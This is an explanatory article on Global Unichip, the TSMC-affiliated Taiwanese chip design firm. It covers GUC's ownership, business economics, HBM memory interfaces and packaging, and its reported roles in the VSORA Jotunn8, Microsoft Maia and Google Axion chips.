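# Global Unichip (GUC), the TSMC affiliate that helps design custom AI chips

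## What does Global Unichip do, and how is it tied to TSMC?

Global Unichip Corp. (GUC, 創意電子) is a Taiwanese company that helps other firms design chips, then usually has the chips made and sells them to those firms. It has no factory. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the largest foundry (a company that manufactures chips designed by others), is both GUC's largest shareholder and its only foundry. GUC's products are application-specific integrated circuits (ASICs), chips designed for one customer or one kind of work. They go into storage drives, network equipment and cars, but most of GUC's revenue now comes from chips for data centres.

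### Why a cloud company hires a design firm

Hyperscalers, companies such as Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta that run very large cloud data centres, know what their AI models need from a processor. A chip built for those models can use less electricity than a general-purpose graphics processor and may cost less. But turning an idea for a chip into a design that a foundry can make takes a large team that knows the rules of the newest manufacturing process, and a company that produces one chip every year or two would struggle to keep that team busy. A design-services firm keeps its team busy by working for many customers.

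In the handbook for its *2026 Annual Shareholders' Meeting* (2026), GUC's management gives two more reasons for customers to buy its services. Cloud companies are in a hurry, so they want ready-made IP blocks (pieces of a chip design that can be licensed and reused). AI processors also increasingly consist of several chips in one package, which makes the engineering harder. GUC has a commercial interest in making this case, but demand does seem to be growing. The market researcher TrendForce expects servers built around ASICs to make up 27.8% of AI server shipments in 2026 and nearly 40% by 2030 (*CSPs Accelerate ASIC Push in 2H26*, 2026).

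### From specification to finished chip

According to a GUC leaflet, a customer can hand over the job at four points, which in order of the work are "spec-in", "netlist-in", "GDS-in" and "mask-in".

1. Specification. The customer decides what the chip must do, how fast, and on how much power. A customer that hands over here has a spec-in job, and GUC's engineers help work out the architecture.
2. Logic. Engineers describe the chip's behaviour in code, and software translates the code into a netlist, which lists the logic gates and the connections between them. A cloud company with its own chip team will usually want to keep this step, since the logic holds the ideas that make the chip worth building. It can then hand over the netlist.
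3. Physical design, or back-end design. GUC places the gates on the silicon and routes the wires between them, so that signals arrive on time and no part of the chip overheats.
4. Verification. This runs alongside the two previous steps more than after them. Whoever wrote the logic simulates it, and whoever drew the layout checks that it matches the netlist and obeys the foundry's rules. An error that slips through can cost months and a new set of masks, the stencils for printing each layer of the chip.
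5. Tape-out. GUC sends the finished layout to TSMC as a GDSII file. A customer with its own layout team can hand over at this point (GDS-in).
6. Wafers. TSMC makes the masks and prints the circuits onto silicon wafers. A customer that already has masks can bring GUC in just for what remains (mask-in).
7. Packaging. TSMC or an outside packaging house mounts the chip in a package that GUC can design. For AI processors this often means CoWoS, TSMC's method for joining a processor and its high-bandwidth memory side by side.
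8. Test and delivery. GUC engineers the tests, looks into failures and manages the supply chain up to shipment.

Companies like to announce tape-out, but it does not show that the chip works. GUC taped out one of its own 3-nanometre designs, a link between chips, in November 2023 and validated the silicon only in the third quarter of 2025. Customers also hand over their designs at different stages, so a trade press report that GUC has "won" a company's chip could describe anything from architecture work to buying wafers for a layout that somebody else drew.

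### What TSMC owns, and what GUC gets for it

GUC's founders signed its articles of incorporation in December 1997, and the company dates from 1998. It took its present English name in October 1998, according to the investor site StoxRay. It is headquartered in the Hsinchu Science Park and employs about 800 people, few for a company that has taken more than 600 designs into production. It trades on the Taiwan Stock Exchange as 3443. In the second half of 2026, Google's finance page listed its market value as about NT$1.1 trillion, very roughly US$35 billion.

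TSMC has a great deal of influence over GUC but not outright control. It held 34.84% of GUC's shares on 23 March 2026, by GUC's count. Two months later, TSMC's representatives won four of the nine board seats and independent directors won the other five, according to GUC's *Year 2026 Annual General Shareholders' Meeting Resolution* (2026). Only about 80% of all shares were represented at the meeting, so TSMC's stake made up roughly 44% of the votes present. One of TSMC's four representatives, Sean Tai, had also signed GUC's 2025 business report as a manager.

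The clearest benefit to GUC of its ties to TSMC is that it works on new technology early. It belongs to TSMC's partner programmes for IP, design and packaging, and in September 2024 it taped out a test chip on a version of TSMC's 2-nanometre process, about a year before TSMC began volume production at 2 nanometres. That head start helps GUC win business, because customers planning a 2-nanometre chip want engineers who have already learned from mistakes on another design. Other design firms also belong to TSMC's programmes, so GUC's advantage over them is probably a matter of degree.

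The drawback for GUC is that it depends on TSMC. *Global UniChip Corp*, a partner page on TSMC's website, describes TSMC as GUC's "sole foundry supplier". If TSMC raises its prices or runs out of capacity, GUC has no other foundry to turn to. It also cannot offer nervous customers a second source at Samsung or Intel.

There is little evidence that being a TSMC affiliate gets GUC scarce wafers when other firms cannot get them. In March 2026 TrendForce relayed a Taiwanese press report in which ASIC firms described 3-nanometre wafers and packaging as sold out through the end of the year. GUC did get wafers. Its revenue from 3-nanometre products rose from NT$3.3 billion in the first nine months of 2025 to NT$22.6 billion in the same period of 2026, according to Quartr's *Global Unichip Q3 2026 earnings summary* (2026), a machine-made digest of the company's filings. But a design firm did not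 need TSMC as a parent to get 3-nanometre production. The same TrendForce article reported that Alchip, a Taiwanese competitor outside the TSMC group, was preparing to mass-produce a 3-nanometre chip for Amazon in the second quarter.

Judging by its balance sheet, GUC also appears to pay in advance to reserve supply. At the end of 2024 it had prepaid NT$5.6 billion for purchases and held NT$9.3 billion in advance payments from customers. A year later its own prepayments had fallen to NT$2.1 billion and its inventories had grown from NT$2.8 billion to NT$10.1 billion, which is consistent with GUC receiving supply it had already paid for.

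Quartr's *Global Unichip (3443) Q4 2025 earnings summary* (2026) mentions "new long-term supply agreements" from the third quarter of 2025, without terms or a counterparty, and GUC lists "wafer capacity provision" among the services that ASIC design firms offer. Both suggest that GUC can arrange capacity for its customers. TSMC may also give GUC priority over Alchip and other design firms, but that is an inference that neither source confirms. TSMC would have a reason not to, since those firms and their customers are its customers too.

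### Design fees and chip sales

GUC earns money in two ways, which have very different economics. Non-recurring engineering (NRE) is the one-time fee for designing a chip, and GUC usually reports it together with licence fees for its IP blocks. Turnkey revenue comes from finished chips, for which GUC buys the wafers, packaging and testing, then charges the customer those costs plus a margin.

Suppose a design firm collects NT$1 billion in NRE in its first year and spends NT$0.5 billion on the work. Its gross margin (the share of revenue left after the direct cost of what it sold) is 50%. In the second year it does the same amount of design work, and the first chip goes into production. It sells NT$9 billion of finished chips, for which it paid suppliers NT$7.65 billion, so its margin on those chips is 15%.

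| Illustrative figures, NT$ billion | Year 1 | Year 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NRE revenue | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Turnkey revenue | 0 | 9.0 |
| Direct costs | 0.5 | 8.15 |
| Gross profit | 0.5 | 1.85 |
| Gross margin | 50% | 18.5% |

Revenue is ten times higher but gross profit is not quite four times higher, so the margin has fallen sharply even though nothing went wrong. Most of the new revenue goes to the foundry and the packaging houses. If the customer had bought its own wafers, the same chips would exist, but the design firm would have reported a tenth of the sales. Turnkey revenue is therefore a poor measure of how much engineering a firm does.

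Gross margin also rises when NRE makes up more of sales. Alchip (2025) reported that its revenue fell from US$297.4 million to US$223 million between the second and third quarters of 2025, while gross profit stayed at about US$62 million. NRE had risen to between 30% and 40% of sales, and the gross margin went from 21% to 28%.

GUC's audited revenue rose 36% in 2025, from NT$25.0 billion to NT$34.1 billion, but its gross margin fell from 32.4% to 24.8%. GUC attributes the fall to the larger share of turnkey business, which brought in NT$25.7 billion, compared with NT$8.4 billion from non-recurring engineering (NRE). Gross profit rose by only about NT$0.35 billion on NT$9.1 billion of additional sales.

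Growth since then has been much faster. Revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was NT$44.1 billion, double the same period a year earlier. Turnkey contributed NT$38.1 billion and NRE NT$6.0 billion. Gross profit was just under NT$10 billion, already more than in all of 2025, at a margin of 22.6%. According to Design & Reuse's *GUC Monthly Sales Report* (2026), October added NT$8.4 billion, 82% of it turnkey, bringing the unaudited ten-month total to NT$52.5 billion.

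The quarterly numbers below are a useful check on the company's explanation. They come from the digests already mentioned and from Quartr's *Global Unichip (3443) Q2 2025 earnings summary* (2025), *Global Unichip (3443) Q1 2026 earnings summary* (2026) and *Global Unichip (3443) Q2 2026 earnings summary* (2026). The turnkey shares for 2025 are calculated from reported growth rates and could be off by about a percentage point.

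| Quarter | Revenue, NT$ billion | Turnkey share | Gross margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Q1 2025 | 7.0 | 81% | 28.1% |
| Q2 2025 | 6.1 | 66% | 33.3% |
| Q3 2025 | 8.6 | 67% | 24.2% |
| Q4 2025 | 12.4 | 83% | 19.0% |
| Q1 2026 | 11.4 | 86% | 27.2% |
| Q2 2026 | 13.9 | 83% | 21.5% |
| Q3 2026 | 18.8 | 89% | 20.6% |

The mix of business explains part of this. The highest margin came in the quarter with the smallest turnkey share, and margins were mostly low in quarters with a large turnkey share. But between the second and third quarters of 2025, the mix barely changed and the margin fell nine points. Between the last quarter of 2025 and the first of 2026, the turnkey share rose slightly and the margin rose eight points. So some chips, and probably some design projects, must earn GUC far higher margins than others, though the company does not publish margins by project.

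It is harder to tell how much of the revenue comes from AI. According to Quartr's summary, "Cloud" accounted for 83% of sales, or NT$36.4 billion, in the first nine months of 2026, and a separate "Edge AI" category for another NT$4.2 billion. But GUC's 2025 business report included cryptocurrency-mining chips in the cloud category, along with AI servers and high-performance computing, and gave a single growth figure of 83% for all three. If the category still has the same contents, the 2026 cloud share is an upper limit on data-centre AI's share of sales, which could be much lower.

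Products on 3-nanometre wafers made up about 59% of turnkey revenue in those nine months, and chips at 16 nanometres and above made up about a quarter. This shows how quickly the business has moved to leading-edge processes, but it doesn't separate AI chips from mining chips, since both use advanced processes.

### Rivals, and the MediaTek talk

Alchip is the closest match to GUC. It sells the same combination of design work and finished chips, and its margins move for the same reason. Broadcom and Marvell, both American, are much larger and sell many products besides custom chips, including their own networking products. They also own much of the circuitry for moving data at high speed, so a cloud company that hires them buys proprietary technology as well as engineering hours. MediaTek is best known for its own smartphone processors and began making cloud ASICs recently. TrendForce, again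 relaying Taiwanese press, reported that MediaTek's first cloud ASICs would ship in the second half of 2026, with revenue from them above US$1 billion that year and tens of billions expected in 2027.

Growth on that scale takes cash, because a turnkey supplier may have to pay for wafers well before its customer pays for chips. *MediaTek-Global Unichip tie-up talk puts TSMC's AI ASIC ecosystem on watch* (Chen, 2026), published in the Taiwanese technology newspaper DIGITIMES on 24 June 2026, reported talk of MediaTek and GUC joining forces. The need for cash may be part of the background. A tie-up would combine MediaTek's larger business and its own designs with GUC's packaging experience and link to TSMC. TSMC owns more than a third of GUC, so any deal involving shares would very likely need its consent.

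No deal appears to have followed, and neither company seems to have confirmed any negotiations. Two months later, a headline in DIGITIMES's *News tagged GUC* described MediaTek, GUC and Alchip as being in a "funding war", each raising money for its own ASIC business. In November, GUC was still publishing its monthly sales as a separate company.

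## How does GUC connect an AI chip to its memory?

GUC licenses two IP blocks that let a processor use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and it designs much of the package that holds the processor and memory together. HBM is a stack of memory chips that sits beside the processor. An AI chip running a language model repeatedly reads the model's weights from memory as it generates text, so it often spends more time waiting for data than doing arithmetic. In that case, a faster link to memory can help more than extra computing circuits.

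GUC connects an AI chip to its memory with two blocks. The memory controller is the logic that orders and schedules reads and writes, and the PHY (short for "physical layer") is the circuit that sends and receives the electrical signals.

### One read, there and back

1. A computing unit needs data that the processor doesn't already hold. It sends a request with an address across the chip to the controller responsible for that address.
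2. The controller translates the address into a place in the stack. An HBM3 stack has 32 independent sections with 32 data pins each. Each section contains many banks, which are grids of memory cells in rows and columns. The controller puts the request in a queue, and when the right bank is free it issues one command to open the row and another to read from it.
3. The PHY turns the commands into precisely timed signals. These leave through tiny bumps on the underside of the processor and travel a few millimetres through the interposer, a wiring layer beneath both chips.
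4. A base chip at the bottom of the stack passes the signals up through vertical wires to the right layer. The bank copies the whole row into a set of amplifiers, and the stack sends back the requested part as a burst of bits, along with a timing signal.
5. The PHY uses the timing signal to read each bit at the right moment. At 12 gigabits per second (Gbps) per pin, a bit lasts 83 picoseconds. The controller checks the data for errors and returns it to the computing unit.

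### Why random reads waste bandwidth

A bank can have only one row open at a time. Reads from the open row are quick, but to read a different row the bank has to close the first and open the second, and it delivers no data during the switch.

Suppose a bank takes 45 nanoseconds to close one row and open another, and each request is for 64 bytes. At 8.4 Gbps, 32 pins transfer 64 bytes in 1.9 nanoseconds. If every request went to a new row of the same bank, the pins would be busy about 4% of the time. The controller avoids this by having other banks open their rows in the meantime, and about 24 banks working in rotation would keep the pins constantly busy. At 12 Gbps the transfer takes only 1.3 nanoseconds, so the controller would need about 34 banks. GUC (2023) said when it announced its 5-nanometre HBM3 results that memory makers keep raising the speed of the pins, but the basic timing of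 the cells doesn't change, so controllers have to become more sophisticated.

Where it can, the controller serves requests for an open row together. It also groups reads with reads and writes with writes, because the same pins carry data in both directions and each reversal leaves a gap. It has to leave time for refresh as well, since memory cells leak charge and need regular rewriting. Requests that don't fit the current group have to wait, though not indefinitely, so high utilisation tends to bring some extra delay.

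Bus utilisation is the share of the theoretical maximum bandwidth that a memory connection achieves in practice. In April 2023, GUC (2023) reported utilisation above 90% for its HBM3 controller under random access. GUC (2025) reported about 90% for random reads and writes with HBM4. The company promised "high bandwidth utilization" for the newest version, HBM4E, but gave no figure (Design & Reuse, *GUC Announces 2nm 16 Gbps HBM4E IP*).

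Over 90% at random access would be good, but GUC did not publish the size of the requests, the mix of reads and writes or the length of the queue. A random request for 256 bytes is much easier to serve efficiently than one for 64 bytes, so it's hard to compare GUC's number with a competitor's. Random access probably also matters less for AI than it sounds, because reading a model's weights mostly means reading long runs of neighbouring data, which a decent controller should handle well.

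### From pins to terabytes

The peak bandwidth of a stack follows from its data pins and their speed:

bandwidth per stack = data pins × bits per second per pin ÷ 8

Dividing by 8 converts bits to bytes. For HBM3 at GUC's 8.4 Gbps, this gives 1,024 × 8.4 ÷ 8 = 1,075 gigabytes per second, or about 1.08 terabytes per second (TB/s). HBM4 has twice as many pins, so at 12 Gbps it gives 2,048 × 12 ÷ 8 = 3,072 gigabytes per second, or about 3.07 TB/s. Doubling the pins contributes more to the increase than the 43% faster signalling.

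TechInsights' *Samsung 12Hi HBM from AMD MI350X Floorplan Analysis* (2025) lists Samsung's HBM3E, the faster successor to HBM3, at 9.8 Gbps per pin and 1,250 gigabytes per second, close to the 1,254 that the formula gives.

GUC advertises its HBM4 interface as having "2.5x bandwidth". Dividing the interface's 3.07 TB/s by 2.5 gives 1.23 TB/s for the older memory, or 9.6 Gbps on each of 1,024 pins. GUC called that memory HBM3 in April 2025, but GUC (2026) called it HBM3E while using the same 2.5x figure. HBM3E fits better, because 9.6 Gbps is an HBM3E speed and the fastest HBM3 interface in GUC's 2023 list ran at 8.6 Gbps. Compared with that HBM3 interface, the HBM4 interface would have about 2.8x the bandwidth.

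### What GUC has taped out, tested and sold

GUC's announcements cover designs at very different stages of development. The speeds below are all GUC's own figures. N3P and N2P are improved versions of TSMC's 3-nanometre and 2-nanometre processes.

| Announced | Memory | Process and speed per pin | Stage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 2023 | HBM3 | 3 nm, 8.6 Gbps | Test chip taped out |
| September 2023 | HBM3 | 5 nm, 8.4 Gbps | Working test silicon with a vendor's memory |
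| April 2025 | HBM4 | N3P, 12 Gbps | Test chip taped out |
| April 2026 | HBM4 | 3 nm, 12 Gbps | Working demonstration with a partner's memory |
| April 2026 | HBM3E | 3 nm, "15% above specification" | In customers' products |
| September 2026 | HBM4E | N2P, 16 Gbps | Taped out, no measurements published |

The HBM3E entry is the best evidence that the technology works outside GUC's laboratory. However, GUC doesn't explain which specification it means or name the customers, so the entry doesn't show whether Microsoft's Maia is among them. GUC also says that customers' production chips have used its HBM interfaces since 2020. It therefore has several years of manufacturing experience with older versions, although its headline speeds usually come from test chips.

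HBM4E, a faster version of HBM4, is at a much earlier stage. GUC has signed off the timing at 16 Gbps, meaning its engineers' analysis shows that the circuit can run at that speed across the planned operating conditions. GUC describes the design as "adopted in customer AI ASICs", but a customer can adopt an IP block long before it has a chip. With HBM4, a year passed between the tape-out announcement and the demonstration. A similar gap would put an HBM4E demonstration in the second half of 2027. GUC's plans, as published by Design & Reuse, also included a 3-nanometre HBM4E interface, but the September announcement covers only the 2-nanometre one.

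The memory is also new. DIGITIMES's *三星甫宣布送樣 SK海力士火速跟進12層HBM4E樣品供貨* (2026) reported in June that SK hynix had supplied HBM4E samples to major customers, after Samsung announced its own samples in late May. SK hynix's version reaches 4 TB/s per stack (Mujtaba, *SK Hynix Previews HBM4E Memory at Computex*, 2026). That matches GUC's target, since 2,048 pins at 16 Gbps give 4.1 TB/s.

### Designing the package

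An ordinary circuit board can't carry so many connections in so little space. Each data pin needs its own wire, which means more than a thousand for one HBM3E stack, with power and control wiring on top, as the semiconductor newsletter SemiAnalysis' *Scaling the Memory Wall* explains. TSMC's CoWoS packaging comes in three versions, which differ mainly in the interposer:

- CoWoS-S has an interposer made from one large piece of silicon. It allows very fine wiring, but big pieces of silicon are expensive and difficult to make.
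- CoWoS-R has copper wires in layers of polymer. The wires are coarser, but the material is more flexible and the package needs no large silicon interposer.
- CoWoS-L combines the two. Most of the interposer is polymer, with small silicon bridges where neighbouring chips need dense wiring. This suits very large packages.

GUC verified its HBM3 interfaces on the S and R versions, used the R version for the HBM4 test chip, and taped out HBM4E on the L version. It says the HBM4E design supports all three.

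A customer that buys the PHY still needs somebody to design the wires between it and the memory. GUC offers to do this. According to TSMC, it also designs the substrate under the interposer and simulates the package's electrical, thermal and mechanical behaviour.

The simplest interposer layout puts the PHY directly opposite the memory stack and runs the wires straight across. But the edge of a processor doesn't always line up with its stacks. GUC's layouts let the wires run at an angle, which gives the customer more freedom in arranging the chip.

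The wires also have to deliver a clean signal. Closely spaced wires interfere with one another, and at 16 Gbps the receiver has only 62.5 picoseconds for each bit. Thousands of circuits switching at once can also pull the voltage down and upset the timing. HBM4 makes both problems harder to solve. SemiAnalysis points out that the HBM4 PHY needs extra power lines, which take space away from the signal wires just as the number of pins doubles.

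Heat can reduce the memory's bandwidth as well as its reliability. Hot memory cells leak charge faster and need more frequent refreshes, which take time away from reads. The memory stacks sit next to a processor that may draw hundreds of watts, and GUC's thermal simulations are meant to catch overheating before manufacture.

Testing is unusually important because a fault found after assembly can mean throwing away good processors and expensive memory along with the bad part. GUC designs test circuits into the chip and handles production testing. It also builds in monitors from the Israeli company proteanTecs that check the signal on each wire while the chip runs. If a connection starts to fail, the chip can switch to a spare.

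### Links between chiplets

The chiplets (smaller chips that work as one) in a large AI processor also need fast links to each other. GUC sells its own link, GLink, and versions of an open standard called Universal Chiplet Interconnect Express (UCIe). GLink-2.5D connects chiplets placed side by side, and GLink-3D connects stacked chips.

The 2023 version of GLink-2.5D carries 2.5 terabits per second in each direction for every millimetre of chip edge. In February, GUC taped out a UCIe link that should carry 10.5 (GUC, 2026). The link supports version 3.0 of the UCIe standard, but version 4.0 has since come out, according to a November report, *차세대 칩렛 표준 'UCIe 4.0' 나왔다…AI 반도체 메모리 병목 해소에 방점* (권, 2026). UCIe is an open standard, which makes it easier to combine chiplets from different suppliers, whereas GLink needs GUC's circuit at both ends.

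GUC and Ayar Labs, which makes optical links, have a joint design that would send data out of the processor package as light. GUC is also working with Wiwynn, a server maker, to plan chips together with their racks and liquid cooling (Wiwynn, 2026).

### Jotunn8, a documented case

VSORA, a French chip company, designed Jotunn8 for inference, which means running trained AI models. VSORA and GUC have both said publicly who did what on the project, unlike with many of GUC's reported AI projects.

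VSORA supplied a netlist, and GUC managed the work from there through manufacturing, including physical design, chiplet integration, and simulation of signals, power and heat (GUC, 2025). The chip is made on TSMC's 5-nanometre process and uses GUC's GLink-2.5D between the chiplets, along with its HBM3E controller and PHY running at 8.4 Gbps. GUC (2026) identified the packaging as CoWoS-S, with an interposer of roughly 2,500 square millimetres, about three times the largest area that a lithography machine can print in one exposure.

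According to DataCentreNews UK, Jotunn8 has 288 gigabytes of HBM3E. That capacity is consistent with eight stacks of 36 gigabytes, a standard HBM3E size. If it has eight stacks, each with a peak bandwidth of 1.075 TB/s, the total would be about 8.6 TB/s.

It is less clear whether customers can get the chip. On 27 October 2025, VSORA (2025) announced a "production launch" and expected full volume production in the first quarter of 2026. GUC announced the tape-out four weeks later, so "production" probably meant that the first wafers were being made. If so, VSORA most likely relied on simulation for its claims of three times the real-world performance of leading chips at less than half the power.

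In May 2026, GUC showed Jotunn8 at a TSMC event and wrote of a "reliable path to production". VSORA's chief executive also spoke of ramping up production in an announcement carried by Design & Reuse. In August, Evertiq's *Ardian Semiconductor invests in French fabless firm VSORA* (2026) reported that the investment firm Ardian had bought a minority stake in VSORA, and quoted the chief executive saying that the money would "accelerate the deployment of Jotunn8". None of these statements names a customer or reports a shipment. Jotunn8 is good evidence that GUC can take a complex HBM design from netlist to silicon, but it is not yet good evidence that the resulting chip sells.

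### Could a customer get this elsewhere?

HBM follows a published industry standard, so a customer doesn't need GUC's interface to use memory from Samsung, SK hynix or Micron. Synopsys and Cadence, best known for chip-design software, license both controllers and PHYs. Rambus licenses controllers, but sold its PHY business to Cadence in 2023. Broadcom and Marvell have their own HBM interfaces for the custom chips they design. Smaller suppliers include the Chinese company Innosilicon, which has unveiled HBM4 technology, according to Design & Reuse's *Innosilicon’s LPDDR6 Memory IP Lands at Major Korean DRAM Maker*.

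A customer can also split the work, for example by licensing a PHY from Synopsys and paying GUC to lay out the chip around it. So a report that GUC worked on a processor doesn't necessarily mean that GUC supplied its memory interface.

Switching suppliers is much harder once a project is under way. A PHY is specific to a manufacturing process, and its position affects the layout of the processor, the interposer and the power supply, so replacing it late could mean redoing months of work. GUC can design all these parts together and has already tried many of them in TSMC silicon, which makes it hard to replace mid-design. A customer could still choose another company for the next generation of its chip.

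Some customers may also consider alternatives to CoWoS. DIGITIMES's *英特爾啟動9倍光罩封裝量產 三大記憶廠HBM認證均已到位* (2026) reported on 4 December that Intel had qualified HBM from all three memory makers for EMIB, its packaging method, while TSMC's packaging remained in short supply. EMIB puts small silicon bridges in the package substrate instead of using a full interposer. GUC has tuned its memory interfaces for CoWoS, so a customer that moved to EMIB would probably have less reason to choose GUC's interfaces.

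## What did GUC do for Microsoft's Maia and other American cloud chips?

GUC probably did the physical design of Maia 200, Microsoft's second AI chip, and arranged its manufacture. The evidence is two trade reports from May and June 2025, which neither company appears to have confirmed. An October 2025 report links GUC to Axion, Google's general-purpose data-centre processor. Axion may matter more than Maia to GUC's recent growth, but that depends on who an unnamed customer is.

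### Three generations of Maia

Microsoft unveiled its first AI chip, Maia 100, in November 2023. It has more than 100 billion transistors, according to ITPro's *What is Microsoft Maia?*, and TSMC made it on a 5-nanometre process. Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* relays reports that Microsoft designed Maia 100 more for image processing than for generative AI, and that it never ran production AI services at scale.

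Maia 200 followed in January 2026. Microsoft built it for inference and already had it running in a data centre near Des Moines, Iowa, with a site near Phoenix, Arizona, to come next. Hsiao's *Microsoft's Maia 200 volumes set to jump more than tenfold* compares the chip's expected volumes with those of Maia 100, so the increase is less impressive than it sounds if Microsoft hardly used Maia 100.

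Microsoft announced Maia 300 on 12 October 2026 and plans to deploy it in 2027. The table's Maia 200 figures come from Microsoft's *Maia 200*. The Maia 300 figures come from Deutscher's *Microsoft debuts multichiplet Maia 300 inference accelerator* (2026) and HardverFokusz.hu's *Bemutatkozott a Microsoft Maia 300 AI-gyorsítója* (2026), a short Hungarian article that cites Reuters for the manufacturing processes.

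| | Maia 200 | Maia 300 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TSMC process | 3 nm | 2 nm for the four computing chiplets, 3 nm for some others |
| Memory | 216 GB of HBM3E | 288 GB of HBM4 in eight stacks |
| Memory bandwidth | 7 TB/s | 18 TB/s |
| 4-bit operations per second | Over 10 million billion | 13.8 million billion |
| Power | 750 watts | 950 watts |

Memory bandwidth rises about 2.6-fold between the two generations, while peak arithmetic speed rises less than 1.4-fold. One would expect the larger increase in bandwidth from a company whose chips spend much of their time waiting for data.

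It isn't clear how many Maia 300 chips Microsoft will get. In August, TrendForce's *Microsoft Eyes Maia 300 Launch in Sep., Reportedly Seeks 300K TSMC Capacity* (2026) relayed reports that Microsoft wanted capacity for more than 300,000 chips for 2027 and was still negotiating with TSMC. Two months later, HardverFokusz.hu put the number at up to one million. A million chips at 950 watts would draw 0.95 gigawatts, which fits the "gigawatt scale" rollout that *Microsoft builds Maia 300 for inference* (Peddie, 2026) describes. The larger figure is probably a ceiling. Even a million would be well below Google's output, which could reach as many as five million of its own AI chips in 2027, according to a Morgan Stanley estimate in the same TrendForce article.

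In its Maia 200 announcement, Microsoft names TSMC as the manufacturer but doesn't name a design partner. For Maia 100, Microsoft's *Azure Maia for the era of AI* mentions foundry and design-software partners only in general terms. These omissions are weak evidence that GUC wasn't involved, because cloud companies rarely publicize that another company laid out their chip.

### The case for GUC

The most specific claim comes from the market researcher TrendForce's own analysis, *Geopolitical Tensions Fuel a Wave of AI Chip Independence* (May 2025), which said Microsoft was working towards "Maia v2", "with GUC handling physical design and production". It added that Microsoft was working with Marvell on an enhanced version of the chip, partly to reduce development and supply risks. TrendForce gave no source for either statement.

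A month later the Taiwanese newspaper Commercial Times reported that GUC had co-developed Maia 200, according to TrendForce's *ASIC Boom by 2027?* (2025). Seven months before the announcement, the newspaper correctly expected a 3-nanometre chip in about 2026. That makes its report more credible, though 3 nanometres was a fairly safe guess by then.

The two reports may not be independent. TrendForce's news desk works separately from its analysts, but Commercial Times could have read the analysts' note or talked to the same suppliers. Together, the reports are stronger evidence than one source but weaker than two independent ones.

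GUC doesn't appear to have publicly claimed the work. When it announced its partnership with Wiwynn in May 2026, it addressed hyperscalers as a group.

### Maia v2, Braga and Maia 200

"Maia v2" is almost certainly Maia 200. Maia 300 is the third generation and follows Maia 200, so Maia 200 must be the second.

Braga, a code name used by the technology publication The Information, is very probably Maia 200 too. TrendForce's *Microsoft Reportedly Eyes 2027 Interim AI Chip Amid In-House Design Delays* (2025) cites a report by The Information that Microsoft had postponed Braga's mass production from 2025 to 2026. Tom's Hardware describes a delay of about six months to Maia 200, caused by design changes OpenAI requested and turnover in the chip team. The Information also expected Microsoft to combine two Braga chips into a product called "Maia 280", a name that makes sense if one Braga is a Maia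 200. The dates don't match perfectly, because Microsoft had Maia 200 in a working data centre by January 2026, but those racks could have used chips from an early batch.

It is less clear what happened to the enhanced version that TrendForce linked to Marvell. It could have been Maia 280, or Braga-R, which The Information described as a successor to Braga. Maia 300's computing chiplets use a newer process than Braga's, so it is evidently not just two Bragas in one package. Microsoft may have dropped the enhanced version, renamed it or turned it into something else.

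### Marvell and Broadcom

In its May 2026 overview, Tom's Hardware names Marvell as Microsoft's partner on Maia and doesn't mention GUC. It also gives Broadcom and Marvell together roughly 95% of the market for helping to design custom AI chips. GUC is small enough that it could have produced Maia 200 and still fit into the remaining 5%. Its sales for the first nine months of 2026 came to about US$1.4 billion, including non-AI chips, while Broadcom took in US$8.4 billion from AI chips in a single quarter.

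The reports about GUC and Marvell could both be correct. TrendForce mentioned both companies in the same paragraph and linked them to different versions of the chip. They could also have had different jobs on one version, because Marvell owns circuitry for high-speed connections that Microsoft could have licensed while GUC did the layout, but no source describes such a split. The reports would conflict if Marvell had laid out and produced Maia 200 itself, but Tom's Hardware doesn't say which generation Marvell worked on or what it did.

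In December 2025, The Information reported that Microsoft was discussing future custom chips with Broadcom, which would mean switching from Marvell. The talks suggest that Microsoft is willing to change partners between generations, but they have little bearing on Maia 200, which Microsoft deployed in January 2026. Tom's Hardware names Google, OpenAI, Meta, ByteDance and Fujitsu among Broadcom's confirmed customers, but not Microsoft.

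### What the reported job would include

If TrendForce's wording is accurate, Microsoft gave GUC a finished netlist, and GUC handled everything from layout to tested chips. GUC would call this a netlist-in job with turnkey production. The relayed newspaper report uses the term "co-developed", which could mean more than that, but it gives no details.

Microsoft would have done the rest. It says it simulated how language models compute and communicate from the earliest stages of the design, and developed the chip, network and software together (Microsoft). The architecture, the network protocol that links the chips and their programming tools are therefore Microsoft's.

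Microsoft says AI models were running on Maia 200 within days of the first packaged chips arriving. Serious layout errors would probably have shown up then, so whoever did the physical design seems to have done it well. The changes OpenAI requested would have been unwelcome to GUC, because new logic usually means redoing some of the layout, and a six-month delay also postpones revenue from selling finished chips.

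There is no evidence that Maia uses GUC's HBM interface, and the chips' specifications do little to show whether it does. Maia 200's 216 gigabytes would fit six stacks of 36 gigabytes, each supplying about 1.17 TB/s, or 9.1 Gbps per pin. Maia 300's eight stacks would each supply 2.25 TB/s, or 8.8 Gbps per pin. GUC's newest interfaces can run at these speeds, but competing ones probably can too.

### Who worked on Maia 300?

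This is an open question. TrendForce and HardverFokusz.hu mention TSMC's part in Maia 300 but no design partner.

The chip would suit a firm with GUC's skills because it combines seven chiplets and eight memory stacks in one package. Besides the four computing chiplets, Deutscher describes one that manages power and collects operating data, and two that move data in and out of the processor. GUC had taped out a 2-nanometre test chip two years before the announcement, so it could plausibly have done the design work. Marvell and Broadcom could have done it too, and Microsoft may have brought more of the layout in-house.

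Microsoft showed a prototype when Borkar and Dighe (2026) presented the chip in *Deep dive into Azure Maia 300 architecture*, so most of the physical design must be finished. If GUC has the production contract, the revenue should appear in its 2027 sales. If a design firm sold Microsoft 300,000 finished chips at a hypothetical price of US$3,000 each, it would bring in US$900 million, or about NT$28 billion, which is more than half of GUC's total revenue for the first ten months of 2026.

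### Google's Axion

Axion is a central processing unit (CPU), the general-purpose chip that runs databases, websites and the ordinary software around an AI model. It is not an AI accelerator, and server CPUs normally use standard memory modules instead of HBM. So if GUC worked on Axion, that would be evidence of skill with TSMC's newest processes, but not of skill in connecting AI chips to memory.

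TrendForce's *Google’s First Arm-Based CPU Axion Reportedly Built on TSMC 3nm* (October 2025) relayed another Commercial Times report, that GUC was providing design support for Axion and could expect a significant boost to its business in 2026. "Design support" is vaguer than the physical design and production that TrendForce's analysts described for Maia. Tom's Hardware also reports that TSMC makes Axion on a 3-nanometre process, but it cites TrendForce, so it is not an independent source.

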